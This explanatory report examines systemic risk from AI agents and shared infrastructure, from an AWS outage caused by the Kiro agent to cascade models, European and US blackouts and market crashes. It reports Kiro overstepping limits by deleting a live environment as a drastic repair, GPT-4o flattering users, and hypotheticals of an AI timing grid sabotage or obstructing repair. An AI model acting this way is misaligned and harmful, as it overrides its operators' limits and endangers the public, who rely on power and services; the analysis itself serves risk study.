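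Neither account of the December outage disputes that the permissions were too broad or that Kiro carried out the deletion. They disagree over which deserves the blame. Amazon is right that narrower permissions would have prevented the outage whatever tool the engineer used. But the broad permissions mattered only because Kiro chose a drastic repair. The AI's involvement also seems unlikely to be pure coincidence, since Engadget reports that Amazon's leaders had set a goal for 80% of developers to use Kiro every week. Amazon has since required a second person to review changes to live systems.

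The harm was very small. The disruption affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on AWS, in one of AWS's two regions in mainland China. Storage, databases and computing continued as normal, and Amazon says it received no customer inquiries about the disruption.

The December outage lasted 13 hours, nearly as long as the one in October, so the two make a useful comparison. The October outage did more harm because it hit DynamoDB, a database that other services couldn't do without, whereas the December one hit a page of charts. If Kiro had made the same decision about DynamoDB, it could have done as much harm as the October outage. There is no public evidence that AWS gives agents that kind of access to its central systems, and a sensible company would guard those more closely. But AWS presumably didn't mean to give Kiro the access it had in December either.

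### One model, thousands of users

Kiro was one agent in one company. A model that thousands of companies use could fail in all of them even if its copies never communicate, because copies with the same weights tend to respond to the same situation in the same way.

Suppose 10,000 firms use agents that run on one model to maintain their servers, and a popular program changes its "clean" command to delete saved data as well as temporary files. Human administrators would run into the change at different times, so the first to make the mistake could warn the others. But if the model has learned the old meaning, nearly every agent that runs the command on the night of the change will make the same mistake. The number of firms affected also depends on how many use the program, because a shared model can cause the same error across firms only when their agents face the same situation.

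A supplier can also introduce an error by updating the model. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The new version began to flatter people and encourage their anger and impulsive decisions. Automated tests and a trial with a small group of users had looked good, and OpenAI went ahead with the release although some expert testers felt that something was slightly off. It began to withdraw the update three days later. Nobody has measured the harm, but the episode shows that a change in a model's behaviour can get through testing and reach a very large number of people at once, and that a supplier can reverse it for everyone within days.

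Coding models also repeat specific mistakes. Spracklen and colleagues (2025), in *We Have a Package for You!*, had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of code and found that about a fifth of the software packages the models recommended did not exist. When they repeated prompts that had produced an invented name, 43% of the invented names came up again in all ten tries. An attacker can therefore publish harmful code under a name that a model is known to invent and wait for the model's users to install it. The models in the study are now old, and newer ones probably make this mistake less often, but the risk comes from the repetition, since random wrong names would be nearly useless to an attacker.

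Using several models helps only if they make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, models that picked wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company had more errors in common, and so did larger and more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve.

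Having one model check another's work is a common safeguard, but it is weaker when the models make the same mistakes. Suppose each model misses 1% of dangerous commands. If their mistakes are independent, both miss only 0.01% of those commands. If the second model misses half of the commands that the first one misses, the figure is 0.5%, fifty times as high. The second model still halves the number of misses, which may be worth paying for.

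Most of this evidence comes from test questions, some of which have one very tempting wrong option or a wrong answer key, which would make models agree more than they do in practical work. Agents also act over many steps, with different instructions, tools and data, and small early differences can lead them to act quite differently. About 700 agents running on two OpenAI models took part in the July attack on Hugging Face, which suggests that agents don't always diverge. But they were exchanging messages, so the attack is poor evidence of what separate copies would do. No public case so far involves one model making the same destructive mistake at many companies at once.

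The conditions exist for a single failure to affect many organisations at once. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together received 88% of what businesses spent on access to language models in 2025. Each company offers several models, so the share of any single model is lower.

### The outages of November 2026

Over six days in November 2026, several prominent systems failed, and many people suspected an attack or an out-of-control AI. The largest failure, at Microsoft, began on November 12. Its email service, Exchange Online, was down for nearly a day, cutting off 450 million users from their inboxes, according to *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026). Teams, Copilot and the security product Defender also had problems.

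Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) traces the outage to a hidden defect in the gateway servers that connect people to Exchange Online. The defect made a server stop responding under heavy load. Three ordinary conditions produced that load: maintenance had taken some servers out of use, Microsoft had moved Teams traffic onto the same gateways, and usage in North America was at its peak. Microsoft says these conditions together would have done no harm without the defect.

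The outage then got worse because the system, as designed, automatically moved traffic from failed servers to the others. If ten servers each run at 80% of capacity and two of them fail, the other eight must run at 100%, and one more failure overloads all the rest. More than 80% of the affected gateway servers eventually stopped responding, according to CircleID's *How Microsoft’s Exchange Outage Cascaded Across the Globe*. Half of the 32 worst-hit locations had lost more than half of their traffic within 14 minutes.

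Recovery was slow partly because phones and computers kept trying to reconnect. They opened up to 68% more connections than usual, so restored servers risked failing again immediately. Researchers call this a metastable failure, an outage that sustains itself after its trigger has gone. A misbehaving agent that overloaded a service could in principle cause an outage of many hours in the same way, even if someone stopped the agent within minutes.

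On the afternoon of November 13, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted takeoffs across the United States for more than four hours. The suspected source was a new router, a device that directs network traffic, at a radio facility in El Dorado, Arkansas. *What we know about what caused the FAA's nationwide ground stop* (Scribner, 2026) reports the FAA's figure of 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, or at most 250 a second. That load would hardly affect a modern network, but it destabilised old equipment that carries radio and radar signals. More than half of the 22 centres that manage high-altitude traffic reportedly had trouble. Airlines cancelled over 12,000 flights, and about 3,500 aircraft already in the air landed safely.

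By December 1, the explanation was that incompatible routers had flooded the network with messages, according to AP's *Contractor reveals what triggered nationwide FAA ground stop* (2026). L3Harris, the contractor that runs the network, ended the flood by blocking traffic from the Arkansas facility and a radar site in Texas. The FAA then turned off the function responsible on about 60 similar routers.

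The other failures were smaller. On November 16, a software bug at JPMorgan Chase delayed payments, and United Airlines pilots lost several applications for half an hour. The next day, an internal update interrupted Apple's App Store and music service, Marriott's customers had trouble signing in, and the National Security Agency (NSA) lost a network for classified messages during maintenance.

#### Why officials found no common cause

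The organisations' explanations had little in common. The FBI's deputy director told Congress on November 18 that his agents had found no sign of malicious activity in any of the incidents, as Matishak (2026) reports in *Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech*. The White House's *No Indication of a Cyberattack* (2026) likewise reported no sign of a coordinated attack or a foreign state's involvement. The administration had made this harder to believe by giving several conflicting accounts earlier. The homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, had suggested on television that AI might be responsible, and then told Congress he was 98% sure that no adversary was responsible.

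Outage data support the officials. *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026) reports that the outage-reporting website Downdetector received nearly 6 million complaints from the US in the week to November 16, the most in a year. But Downdetector counted only three major outages in the previous 30 days, fewer than the typical five. If three outages happen at random times in 30 days, all three fall within a single week about one time in seven, so a cluster like this one should happen fairly often without a common cause.

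Microsoft said that AI and agents did not cause its outage. The other companies gave few details, so AI-written code could have contributed to some of their outages, though no evidence shows that it did.

#### How the rush to patch can cause outages

AI had a less direct role, through the thousands of software flaws that AI models have found in recent months. Organisations are hurrying to fix these flaws before attackers use them. A patch changes a working system, so it may conflict with other software, and it often requires a restart, which can reveal that a machine no longer starts properly. Deutscher points out that the less time administrators have to prepare a patch, the greater the risk of human error. More patches also mean more outages, even if staff are as careful as before. If one patch in a thousand causes an outage, a company that goes from 100 patches a year to 1,000 goes from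 one outage a decade to one a year.

The NSA's outage is the clearest case. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that patching after an alert about PHP, a language that runs much of the web, had left some systems unable to "come back up". *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that AI had helped to find the PHP flaws. An earlier outage, at Cloudflare on December 5, 2025, did not involve AI. The company was hurrying to protect its customers from a serious flaw that a human researcher had found in React, a popular tool for building websites. One of its changes triggered an old bug and disrupted 28% of its traffic for about 25 minutes.

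Politicians have gone further. Starks (2026), in *Consensus mounts that tech outages were fueled by patching of AI-discovered vulnerabilities*, quotes Senator Mark Warner, who said that organisations are patching "often all at once" on systems that nobody built for that pace. Congressman James Walkinshaw rejected Clayton's statement that the incidents were unrelated and said they were no coincidence. Walkinshaw and Clayton could both be right, because the same pressure can make separate accidents more likely. But patching explains less of that week than the consensus implies. The FAA's trouble came from a new router, JPMorgan blamed a bug, and Microsoft has not said what its faulty fix from the summer was for. If patching were causing many more outages, Downdetector would probably have counted more major ones than usual, but it counted fewer.

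Patching more slowly would not be safer overall either, because each unpatched flaw gives a worm or an agent a way in. Congressman Jim Himes argued that the fast pace is vital even if it causes more frequent outages. For most organisations, an outage of a few hours is worth accepting to avoid another NotPetya.

### Whether sharing is worth the risk

In 2003, before cloud computing was widespread, Dan Geer, Bruce Schneier and five other security experts argued in *CyberInsecurity* that Microsoft's dominance was dangerous because a flaw in its software could expose nearly every office. They compared this dependence to planting a single crop, which one disease can wipe out.

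The strongest argument for sharing a provider is that a large one often protects systems better than its customers would. In early 2021, Chinese hackers used four previously unknown flaws to break into email servers running Microsoft Exchange, and other groups soon joined them. The attacks hit tens of thousands of organisations that ran their own servers, many of which were slow to install the patch or didn't know they needed it. Exchange Online, the shared version, was not affected. Its customers had nothing to patch, and few small firms could probably have matched the staff who maintained it.

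Two years later, in 2023, hackers linked to China broke into Microsoft's shared email service, Exchange Online. They had obtained a Microsoft signing key, which let them forge the tokens that prove a user has logged in, and they read email at 22 organisations, including the US State and Commerce departments. The US Cyber Safety Review Board found that Microsoft could have prevented this, and that the key, combined with another flaw, could have given the hackers access to essentially any Exchange Online account in the world. The 2021 attacks on separate servers led to far more break-ins, but the 2023 attack put almost every account on the shared service at risk. A misbehaving AI that obtained such a key would have had the same reach, and might have used it against more than 22 organisations.

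How much more reliable a shared provider must be depends on how fast harm grows with the number of failures. In the hundred-firm example, if harm grows in proportion to the number of failures, sharing is worthwhile as long as the provider's chance of failure is below the firms' 1%. If harm grows with the square of that number, the provider must fail fifty times less often than a firm to break even. That gap is plausible between a big cloud company and a dental practice's own server, but much less so between a big cloud company and a large bank's own data centre. There are no good public figures for either comparison, since small organisations rarely record their outages.

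Firms also have little reason to consider the extra harm from failing together when they choose a provider, because it falls largely on customers and the public. Each of the hundred firms faces the same 1% chance of failure whether or not the others use its provider. A manager may even prefer to share a provider with competitors, since few people get fired for an outage that also affected their competitors.

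A provider can also reduce the risk by dividing its own systems into sections that fail independently. If ten groups of ten firms each run on a separate section, the standard deviation in the example falls from about 10 to about 3, and the expected harm under the squared rule falls from 100 to about 11. AWS's regions are meant to fail independently. In December 2025, Kiro's mistake affected only one region, but two months earlier a failure in northern Virginia spread because too many services elsewhere depended on that region.

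## How failures pass between power, communications and other essential services

An outage at a shared provider can also hurt people who are not its customers. When the US air traffic network failed in November 2026, airlines whose own computers worked had to ground their aircraft. Such a cascade can continue after its initial cause is gone, as Microsoft's email outage did that month.

### Four kinds of dependency

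Most studies of the subject use the classification in *Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies* (Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly, 2001). A dependency is physical if one service needs another's material output. For example, a power station may burn coal delivered by a railway that runs on electricity. A dependency is digital ("cyber" in the article) if a service needs information delivered by a computer network, as a power grid does when its operators control switches remotely. It is geographic if one local event, such as a fire on a bridge that carries a power line and a fibre-optic cable, can damage both services. All other dependencies are logical, and they mostly result from human decisions. For example, cheap petrol brings more holidaymakers onto the roads, so traffic jams depend partly on the oil market.

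Penn State World Campus uses the classification in a health care course, on the grounds that planners should examine a hospital's supporting systems together as well as individually. For example, the failure of the Galaxy 4 satellite in 1998, which Rinaldi and his co-authors cite, cut off service to most of the pagers in the United States, including many that hospitals used to call doctors.

An AI agent can act directly only through digital dependencies, but other kinds of dependency can spread the damage further. Logical dependencies are the hardest to see in advance. Petit and Lewis (2016), in *Incorporating Logical Dependencies and Interdependencies into Infrastructure Analyses*, complain that analysts rarely include them and tend to classify them as "human factors". AI could add more of them. For example, two utilities with no cable or data link between them may buy and sell electricity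 at the same moments if both trade on the advice of the same AI model.

### A model in which two networks bring each other down

Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues proposed the best-known mathematical model of these cascades in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (2010). The model has two networks of equal size, which can represent power stations and the computers that control them. Each station is paired with one computer, and neither works without the other. Random links also connect stations to other stations and computers to other computers, with an average of k links each. A station or computer works only while it belongs to its network's main cluster, the one connected group that includes a large share of the whole network.

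The cascade then runs as follows:

1. Some stations fail at random, leaving a share p of them. The computers that depend on the failed stations stop too.
2. The failures break links between stations, so some undamaged stations lose contact with the main cluster and stop.
3. The computers that depend on those stations stop, which cuts off further computers from their own main cluster.
4. The stations that depend on those computers stop, and the process repeats until nothing more breaks away.

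Let S be the share of stations still working at the end. If the power network stood alone, a station would work if it survived the initial failure and had at least one link to the main cluster. For a large random network, this gives:

S = p × (1 − e^(−kS))

With two interdependent networks, the station needs a link to the main cluster and so does its computer, so the second factor appears twice:

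S = p × (1 − e^(−kS))²

This squaring makes the collapse abrupt. When S is small, 1 − e^(−kS) is roughly kS. In the single network, the right-hand side is then about pkS, so even a tiny cluster can sustain itself if pk is more than 1. The network therefore shrinks smoothly as p falls and disappears when p reaches 1/k. In the paired networks, the right-hand side is about pk²S², which is far less than S when S is tiny, so a tiny cluster can't sustain itself. The cascade therefore either stops while much of the system still works or, when p is below 2.4554/k, destroys all of it.

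With four links per node, a single network collapses when only 25% of its nodes survive the initial failure, and a pair collapses at 61%. Solving the two equations for k = 4 gives these results:

| Stations that fail at the start | Still working, single network | Still working, two interdependent networks |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 76% | 71% |
| 30% | 65% | 56% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 40% | 53% | 0% |
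| 75% | 0% | 0% |

An operator who saw the paired system lose 38% of its stations would have little warning that losing another 2% would destroy it. But Buldyrev and colleagues' 2009 preprint shows that the collapse takes many rounds when the initial damage is close to the threshold. In a real system, people might therefore have time to interrupt it.

In the model, hubs, which are nodes with unusually many links, also make a pair of networks less robust to random failures, because a hub may depend on a poorly connected node in the other network and fail along with it. This reverses the standard result for a single network, which hubs make more robust because most random failures miss them.

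### Why real systems are less fragile than this

Real power grids have too few links for the model to fit them. *Modelling interdependent infrastructures using interacting dynamical models* (Rosato, Issacharoff and colleagues, 2008) uses data in which the Italian high-voltage grid has 310 nodes and 361 lines, an average of 2.3 links per node. When the average, k, is below about 2.46, the threshold 2.4554/k is above 100%, so two random networks of this kind would collapse without any initial failure. Italy's grid and its control network work on most days. A random network represents them poorly because engineers do not place lines at random.

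Other assumptions in the model also exaggerate the danger. Each node depends completely on one partner and has no battery, generator or second supplier. Anything cut off from the main cluster stops at once, whereas a real hospital with its own generator can keep working. Most importantly, the model's communication network can do harm by failing but never helps operators contain a problem, which is one of the main reasons to have such a network.

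In *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*, Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014) tested how much this omission matters. They simulated the 2,383-node Polish grid, removed 5% of its nodes at random and used simplified physics to model how power flowed through the remaining lines. A control centre could use the communication network to spot overloaded lines and adjust supply and demand. The team varied the share of grid nodes connected to that network.

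In the first version of Korkali and colleagues' model, communications kept working when the power failed, as they would with good batteries. In the second, they could fail along with the local power supply. In both, connecting more nodes made the grid more robust. Connecting more nodes made the grid less robust only in a third version, where power equipment stopped as soon as its communication node did. Korkali and colleagues call this case unrealistic because it violates the industry's design standards.

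Simple models can also underestimate how fragile a power grid is. When a line fails, its electricity moves to other lines and may overload a line hundreds of miles away. Korkali and colleagues found that the grid was more fragile when they modelled this than when failures spread only between neighbouring parts of the grid. Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack likewise conclude in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?* (2010) that measures based only on a map of the connections can mislead.

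These simulations are less reassuring about misbehaving AI than about ordinary breakdowns, because each communication node in them either works properly or stops. A misbehaving AI with access to the control centre could send harmful commands through a fully working network, and every extra connection would give it more equipment to control.

### A simpler way to calculate the losses

Economists use input-output models to trace how a fall in one industry's production affects the others. The inoperability input-output model applies the same idea to infrastructure:

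x = Ax + f

Here x lists the share of normal service that each infrastructure loses in total, and f lists the share it loses directly. The coefficients in the matrix A measure how much of one infrastructure's loss passes to another.

Suppose power loses 10% of its service directly, telecoms lose half of whatever share power loses, and power loses 0.3 of whatever share telecoms lose. Then:

power loss = 0.10 + 0.3 × telecoms loss

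telecoms loss = 0.5 × power loss

Substituting the second equation into the first gives a power loss of 0.10 / (1 − 0.15), or about 11.8%, and a telecoms loss of about 5.9%. Tracing the failure round by round gives the same result. The initial 10% power loss disables 5% of telecoms, which removes another 1.5% of power, which disables another 0.75% of telecoms. Each round is 15% as large as the one before, so the added losses soon become negligible.

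The feedback adds less than two percentage points here because the coefficients are moderate. If both were 0.9, the initial 10% would grow to about 53%. Rosato and colleagues point out that the method depends on knowing the coefficients, and operators often keep the necessary data confidential.

Fixed coefficients also don't account for changes over time. A phone mast with a four-hour battery works normally for the first four hours of a power cut, then shuts down. *Dynamic Inoperability Input Output Modeling of a System of Systems* (2025) instead varies the coefficients with the condition of each infrastructure, and applies this method to a power grid and a water network.

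### Italy, 2003

Buldyrev and colleagues present the blackout of September 28, 2003, which cut off nearly all of Italy, as a real example of the cascade they describe. They write that power station shutdowns disabled parts of the internet, which in turn shut down more power stations. The official investigation by UCTE, then the association of continental European grid operators, gives a different account in its *Final Report of the Investigation Committee on the 28 September 2003 Blackout* (2004).

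At 3:01 a.m., electricity jumped from a Swiss power line to a tree, and the line switched off. Its load shifted to other lines, including one that could carry the excess for only about 15 minutes. The Swiss operators did not know about this limit. They phoned Rome at 3:11 to ask Italy to import 300 megawatts less. The reduction took effect ten minutes later but was too small. The planned remedy was to stop Italian pumps that were using about 3,500 megawatts to move water uphill into reservoirs, but the Swiss and Italian operators had no formal agreement about this.

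At 3:25 the second line also discharged to a tree, probably because heat had made it sag. The remaining lines into Italy disconnected within about 12 seconds. Italy then had more demand for electricity than supply, which slowed its generators and lowered the frequency of the current. Automatic systems cut off some customers to restore the balance, but power stations kept disconnecting. The Italian grid collapsed two and a half minutes after it separated from the rest of Europe.

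This sequence did not require the internet to fail, though communications mattered before and after the collapse. Janusz Bialek, a power engineer, blames the delayed response on a lack of proper information links between the Swiss and Italian operators. Rosato and colleagues, whom Buldyrev's team cite as their source on Italy, write that telecom failures hampered the grid's control system while engineers were restoring power. This feedback lengthened the blackout but did not cause it. Rosato and colleagues simulated effects in only one direction, from the grid to a research internet network, and found that faults on the grid had a considerably larger effect on communications.

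The effects outside the grid spread over hours. More than 56 million people lost power, and 30,000 were trapped on trains, according to Johnson's *Analysing the Causes of the Italian and Swiss Blackout, 28th September 2003*. Hospitals had generators, but mobile phone masts began to fail as they lost power, and parts of the internet went down when backup batteries ran out. Most of northern Italy had power again before 8 a.m., but Sicily did not until 9:40 p.m.

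### Spain and Portugal, 2025

The blackout of April 28, 2025 was Europe's most severe in more than 20 years and the first there to result from excessively high voltage. A panel of 49 experts found a combination of causes, according to ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European transmission grid operators.

Grid operators control voltage partly through reactive power, the part of alternating-current power that does no useful work. Absorbing it lowers the voltage, and on the day of the blackout Spain had too little equipment that could do so quickly. Many wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage. Some conventional power stations absorbed less than the rules required. Operators had to switch on other absorbing devices by hand, and at 12:32 p.m. only about 58% of their capacity was connected.

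According to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a protective device then disconnected 355 megawatts of generation in Granada at 12:32:57. The disconnected plants had been absorbing reactive power, so losing them raised the voltage further. Another 727 megawatts disconnected 19 seconds later and 928 megawatts a second after that. By 12:33:21, Spain had lost its alternating-current connections to France and Morocco. Automatic systems cut off customers, as they had in Italy, but this could not fix excess voltage. Cutting demand also reduces the load on power lines, which tends to raise the voltage.

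Spain lost all of its 25,638 megawatts of demand and Portugal all of its 5,900, according to the trade publication Digital Substation. Restoring power took 16 hours in Spain and 12 in Portugal. Communications again declined more slowly than power. Cloudflare measured a drop in Portugal's internet traffic of about half almost at once and about 90% within five hours.

Neither model describes this blackout well. The three disconnections removed about 2,000 megawatts, or 8% of Spanish demand. In the input-output model, an 8% loss with moderate coefficients stays close to 8%, but the actual loss was 100%. Buldyrev's model allows for a sudden total collapse, but it attributes the collapse to two networks damaging each other, while Spain's came from voltage problems within one network. The input-output model works better for the slower effects on other services, if the coefficients rise as batteries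 run down.

### Virginia, 2024

On the evening of July 10, 2024, a disturbance in northern Virginia spread from the power grid to data centres and back. Equipment failed on a high-voltage line in an area dense with data centres, and automatic attempts to reconnect the line caused six brief voltage dips in 82 seconds. About 60 data centres switched to their own backup power, which removed roughly 1,500 megawatts of demand from the grid almost at once.

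The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets standards for grids in the United States and Canada, traced much of this to a rule in the data centres' backup systems. A system that detected three voltage dips within a minute disconnected its building from the grid until someone reconnected it by hand. The rule is sensible for one building, but when it disconnects dozens at once, the grid loses as much demand as a large power station can supply. In this incident, voltage and frequency rose, but operators brought the voltage down and there was no blackout.

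The backup systems worked as designed, so models that start with a failed component cannot represent this common-mode response. The grid coped easily because 1,500 megawatts is well under 1% of demand in the eastern half of North America. The same response would be much more dangerous on a smaller or more heavily strained grid, or if the data centres were several times larger.

### How AI and the grid depend on each other

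Data centres are getting larger, mainly because of AI. The Electric Power Research Institute estimates that they used about a quarter of Virginia's electricity in 2023. Pendleton and colleagues point out that AI also depends on the services that use it, since it needs power, water and communications. A utility could therefore lose an AI tool in the same blackout the tool was meant to help with. Backup generators at the data centre would keep the tool available for a while, but only if the communication lines to the utility also kept working.

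AI agents could affect the grid without access to its control systems. Some of the largest AI data centres draw around a gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) each, and their demand falls sharply when their computing jobs stop. An agent with permission to start and stop jobs at several of them could remove as much demand as the voltage dips in Virginia did. It might do this just to restart a program that had stopped responding.

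A misbehaving AI system can disrupt essential services directly if it is part of their control systems. Pendleton and colleagues compare a bank, where a faulty model might send someone an unnecessary fraud alert, with a power or water utility, where a faulty control system could leave people without electricity or water. The comparison somewhat understates the risk at banks, which can also lose their payment systems, but errors in control systems do have physical effects.

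Research on this risk still relies heavily on imagined cases. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which a grid operator uses an AI assistant that searches manuals, incident reports and notes on the network. An attacker alters one of these sources, and the assistant recommends a switching action that is unsafe but looks plausible. The operator, tired and under time pressure, accepts it. The action strains neighbouring systems, and other tools reuse the same wrong information, which delays recovery.

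This scenario is a case of misuse because an attacker starts it, but an assistant that misread an outdated manual could make the same recommendation, with the same consequences. The scenario also shows that a person in charge of the switches offers little protection without an independent way to check the advice. Thapa and colleagues note that shared models and shared data can spread a failure between systems through connections that don't appear on maps of cables and pipes.

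Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, imagine a grid where many AI agents trade electricity and manage equipment. The agents might copy one another's trades and make prices swing, or drive up prices together without agreeing to. No single agent would have to malfunction. Darius and colleagues write that a mistake in such a grid could cause a widespread blackout and bring society to a complete halt. The blackout is plausible, but their scenarios are meant to identify risks and don't show how likely it is. The complete halt seems exaggerated, since Spain and Portugal lost all their power and had it back within a day.

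### Whether a cascade could outlast the AI that started it

None of these three events involved AI, but they show that a cascade can continue after its trigger is gone. Pruning the Swiss tree at 3:26 a.m. would not have stopped the blackout. Similarly, a company that shut down a misbehaving agent a minute after its first harmful command might be too late to prevent a blackout. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre found that large blackouts typically begin with a trivial event, such as a tree touching a line, which other problems then make worse. A wrong command from an AI could easily be as serious as such an event.

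It doesn't follow that any wrong command could have this effect. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that the first failure, its spread and the failure of each barrier need separate explanations, and that evidence for one step does not establish the others. A credible claim about AI therefore has to name an initiating action, a route along which the failure spreads, and the barriers that fail to stop it. All of these are known for the real events:

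| Event | Initiating failure | Route | Barriers that failed | Where it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, 2003 | A line discharged to a tree | Overloaded lines, then a shortage of power | Too small a cut in imports; too little automatic disconnection of customers | Mostly at Italy's borders |
| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | Generators disconnected | Rising voltage | Slow or inadequate voltage control; automatic disconnection of customers | At the French border, apart from a brief effect on a small area |
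| Virginia, 2024 | Equipment failed on a line | The same backup rule at about 60 data centres | Data centres' ability to stay connected through voltage dips | With the loss of demand; no blackout |

A failure caused by an AI system could follow most of the same steps as Spain's blackout in April 2025. Suppose an AI system controls many solar plants for an electricity trader, misreads a price and cuts all their output at the same moment. ENTSO-E found that some Spanish generators could change their output almost instantly, and that this moved the voltage quickly. Sudden changes in output can therefore disturb the grid, and the safeguards against this were inadequate in April 2025. The AI system's role is still hypothetical, because these studies do not identify one that controls enough plants to have this effect and can change their output all at once without a speed limit or a person's approval.

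Under the N-1 rule, grid operators must keep the grid working after the loss of any one component, then quickly make it safe against the next loss. Italy's blackout happened because operators did not complete the second step in the 24 minutes between the two line failures. An agent that wrongly switched off one line would usually cause no blackout. The rule gives much less protection against an agent that takes the same wrong action at fifty sites, or against fifty agents that run on one model and make the same mistake. Planners who count those sites as separate components would prepare for losing one of them, when all fifty could fail together.

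The risk also depends heavily on whether the AI causes harm by accident or on purpose. Suppose an AI system makes a serious error on a grid once a year, the grid is vulnerable 1% of the time, and the remaining barriers then fail one time in ten. If the errors came at random times, they would cause a blackout about once in a thousand years. A system that was trying to cause a blackout and could recognise when the grid was vulnerable would wait until then, and one in ten of its attempts would succeed. Most failures in the historical record were accidents, so the record probably understates the danger from a capable system that chooses when to act.

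Automatic disconnections can stop a blackout from spreading. Those that isolated Italy and Spain also protected their neighbours, and the rest of Europe kept its power both times. Each grid collapsed within minutes, and most of the harm came during the hours it took to restore power. A misbehaving AI could therefore do more damage by delaying repairs than by starting the blackout, for example by disabling the communications that engineers need to restart power stations. Engineers in Ukraine got around a similar problem in 2015 by operating switches by hand, but that requires enough people who know how.

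## Whether people can respond in time, and what switching systems off would cost

The harm from a failure depends heavily on how quickly people respond, and a response has five stages. People have to notice that something is wrong (detection), find the cause (diagnosis), choose what to do (decision), stop the damage from growing (containment) and get the affected systems working again (restoration).

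### How each stage adds to the harm

In the rough formula for harm, the hours until restoration are the total time these stages take. In the earlier example, a provider's 5,000 customers each lose $1,000 an hour while their databases are gone. A ten-hour outage might consist of one hour for detection, three for diagnosis, one for the decision, one for containment and four for restoration. If the agent deleted everything at once, shortening any stage by an hour would save customers $5 million in total.

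The early hours matter more if the damage is still growing. Suppose the agent instead deletes 500 databases an hour until someone stops it, and the stages take as long as before. When staff contain it after six hours, it has deleted 3,000 databases. The affected firms are offline for seven hours on average, so the loss is $21 million. If staff stop the agent four hours sooner, the loss falls to $5 million. If they instead save those four hours by restoring the databases instantly, it falls only to $9 million. Stopping the spread early matters even more with a worm. At WannaCry's estimated doubling time of 1.2 hours, a four-hour delay multiplies the number of infected machines by about ten.

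Companies have so far been slow to recognise misbehaving AI. OpenAI took nine days and Anthropic took 81. Deciding whether to respond could also take a long time. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, so officials might have to set them during the emergency. Somani and colleagues recommend regular training exercises. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) put a decision of this kind to a simulated US National Security Council.

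Automated systems can also finish doing damage before people complete the first two stages. Two stock market failures show this especially well because exchanges record the time of every trade.

### The Flash Crash of 2010

At 2:32 p.m. New York time on May 6, 2010, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The value of these contracts follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. According to the official report, which Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote in *The Flash Crash*, the program was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. It therefore sold faster whenever trading volume rose, even if its own sales had caused the rise.

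Some traders, many of them using automated programs, make a living by buying from sellers in a hurry and reselling soon afterwards. Kirilenko and colleagues found that these traders' combined holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts, while the mutual fund's program sold about 35,000 in 13 minutes. By 2:45:28, outstanding orders to buy had fallen to less than 1% of their level at the start of the day. The Dow Jones share index also fell 573 points in five minutes, according to testimony two weeks after the crash by Schapiro (2010), who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator.

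At that moment, the exchange's computers automatically paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. They do this to interrupt any chain of stop orders (instructions to sell once the price falls to a set level) that would move the E-mini by more than six index points. Trading then reopens with an auction. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, credits the pause with the recovery, because traders could enter, change and cancel orders while nothing was being sold. The company has an interest in praising its own safeguard, but the timing supports its account. Prices stabilised when trading resumed, and by 3:08 the E-mini had nearly returned to its earlier level.

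The pause did not cover individual shares, and some of them kept falling. An exchange could halt trading in a share, but other exchanges could keep trading it. Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. The exchanges later cancelled these trades. New rules that June closed the gap by requiring all US markets to pause trading in a share if its price moved by 10% within five minutes, according to the SEC's *New Stock-by-Stock Circuit Breakers*. The rules at first covered only S&P 500 shares.

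### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On August 1, 2012, a software fault cost the brokerage firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in about 45 minutes, or roughly $10 million a minute.

When Knight installed new code on the eight servers that sent its orders to the market, a technician missed one. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), that server still contained a program Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the setting that had once switched it on. The old program split customers' orders into smaller ones and was supposed to stop once an order was filled. But in 2005 Knight had moved the function that counted the shares and had not retested the program, so on August 1 it kept sending orders. As a result, 212 small customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

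Knight had a chance to prevent this. From 8:01 a.m., its systems sent staff 97 emails that named the old program, but the company had not designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. When the market opened at 9:30, senior staff noticed a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Nothing connected the limit to the servers. The account also combined trades from several sources, so staff could not quickly trace them. Technicians then made the fault worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old program on those as well.

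Knight stayed connected to the market throughout. The SEC criticised Knight for giving technicians no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. The SEC also found that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the event.

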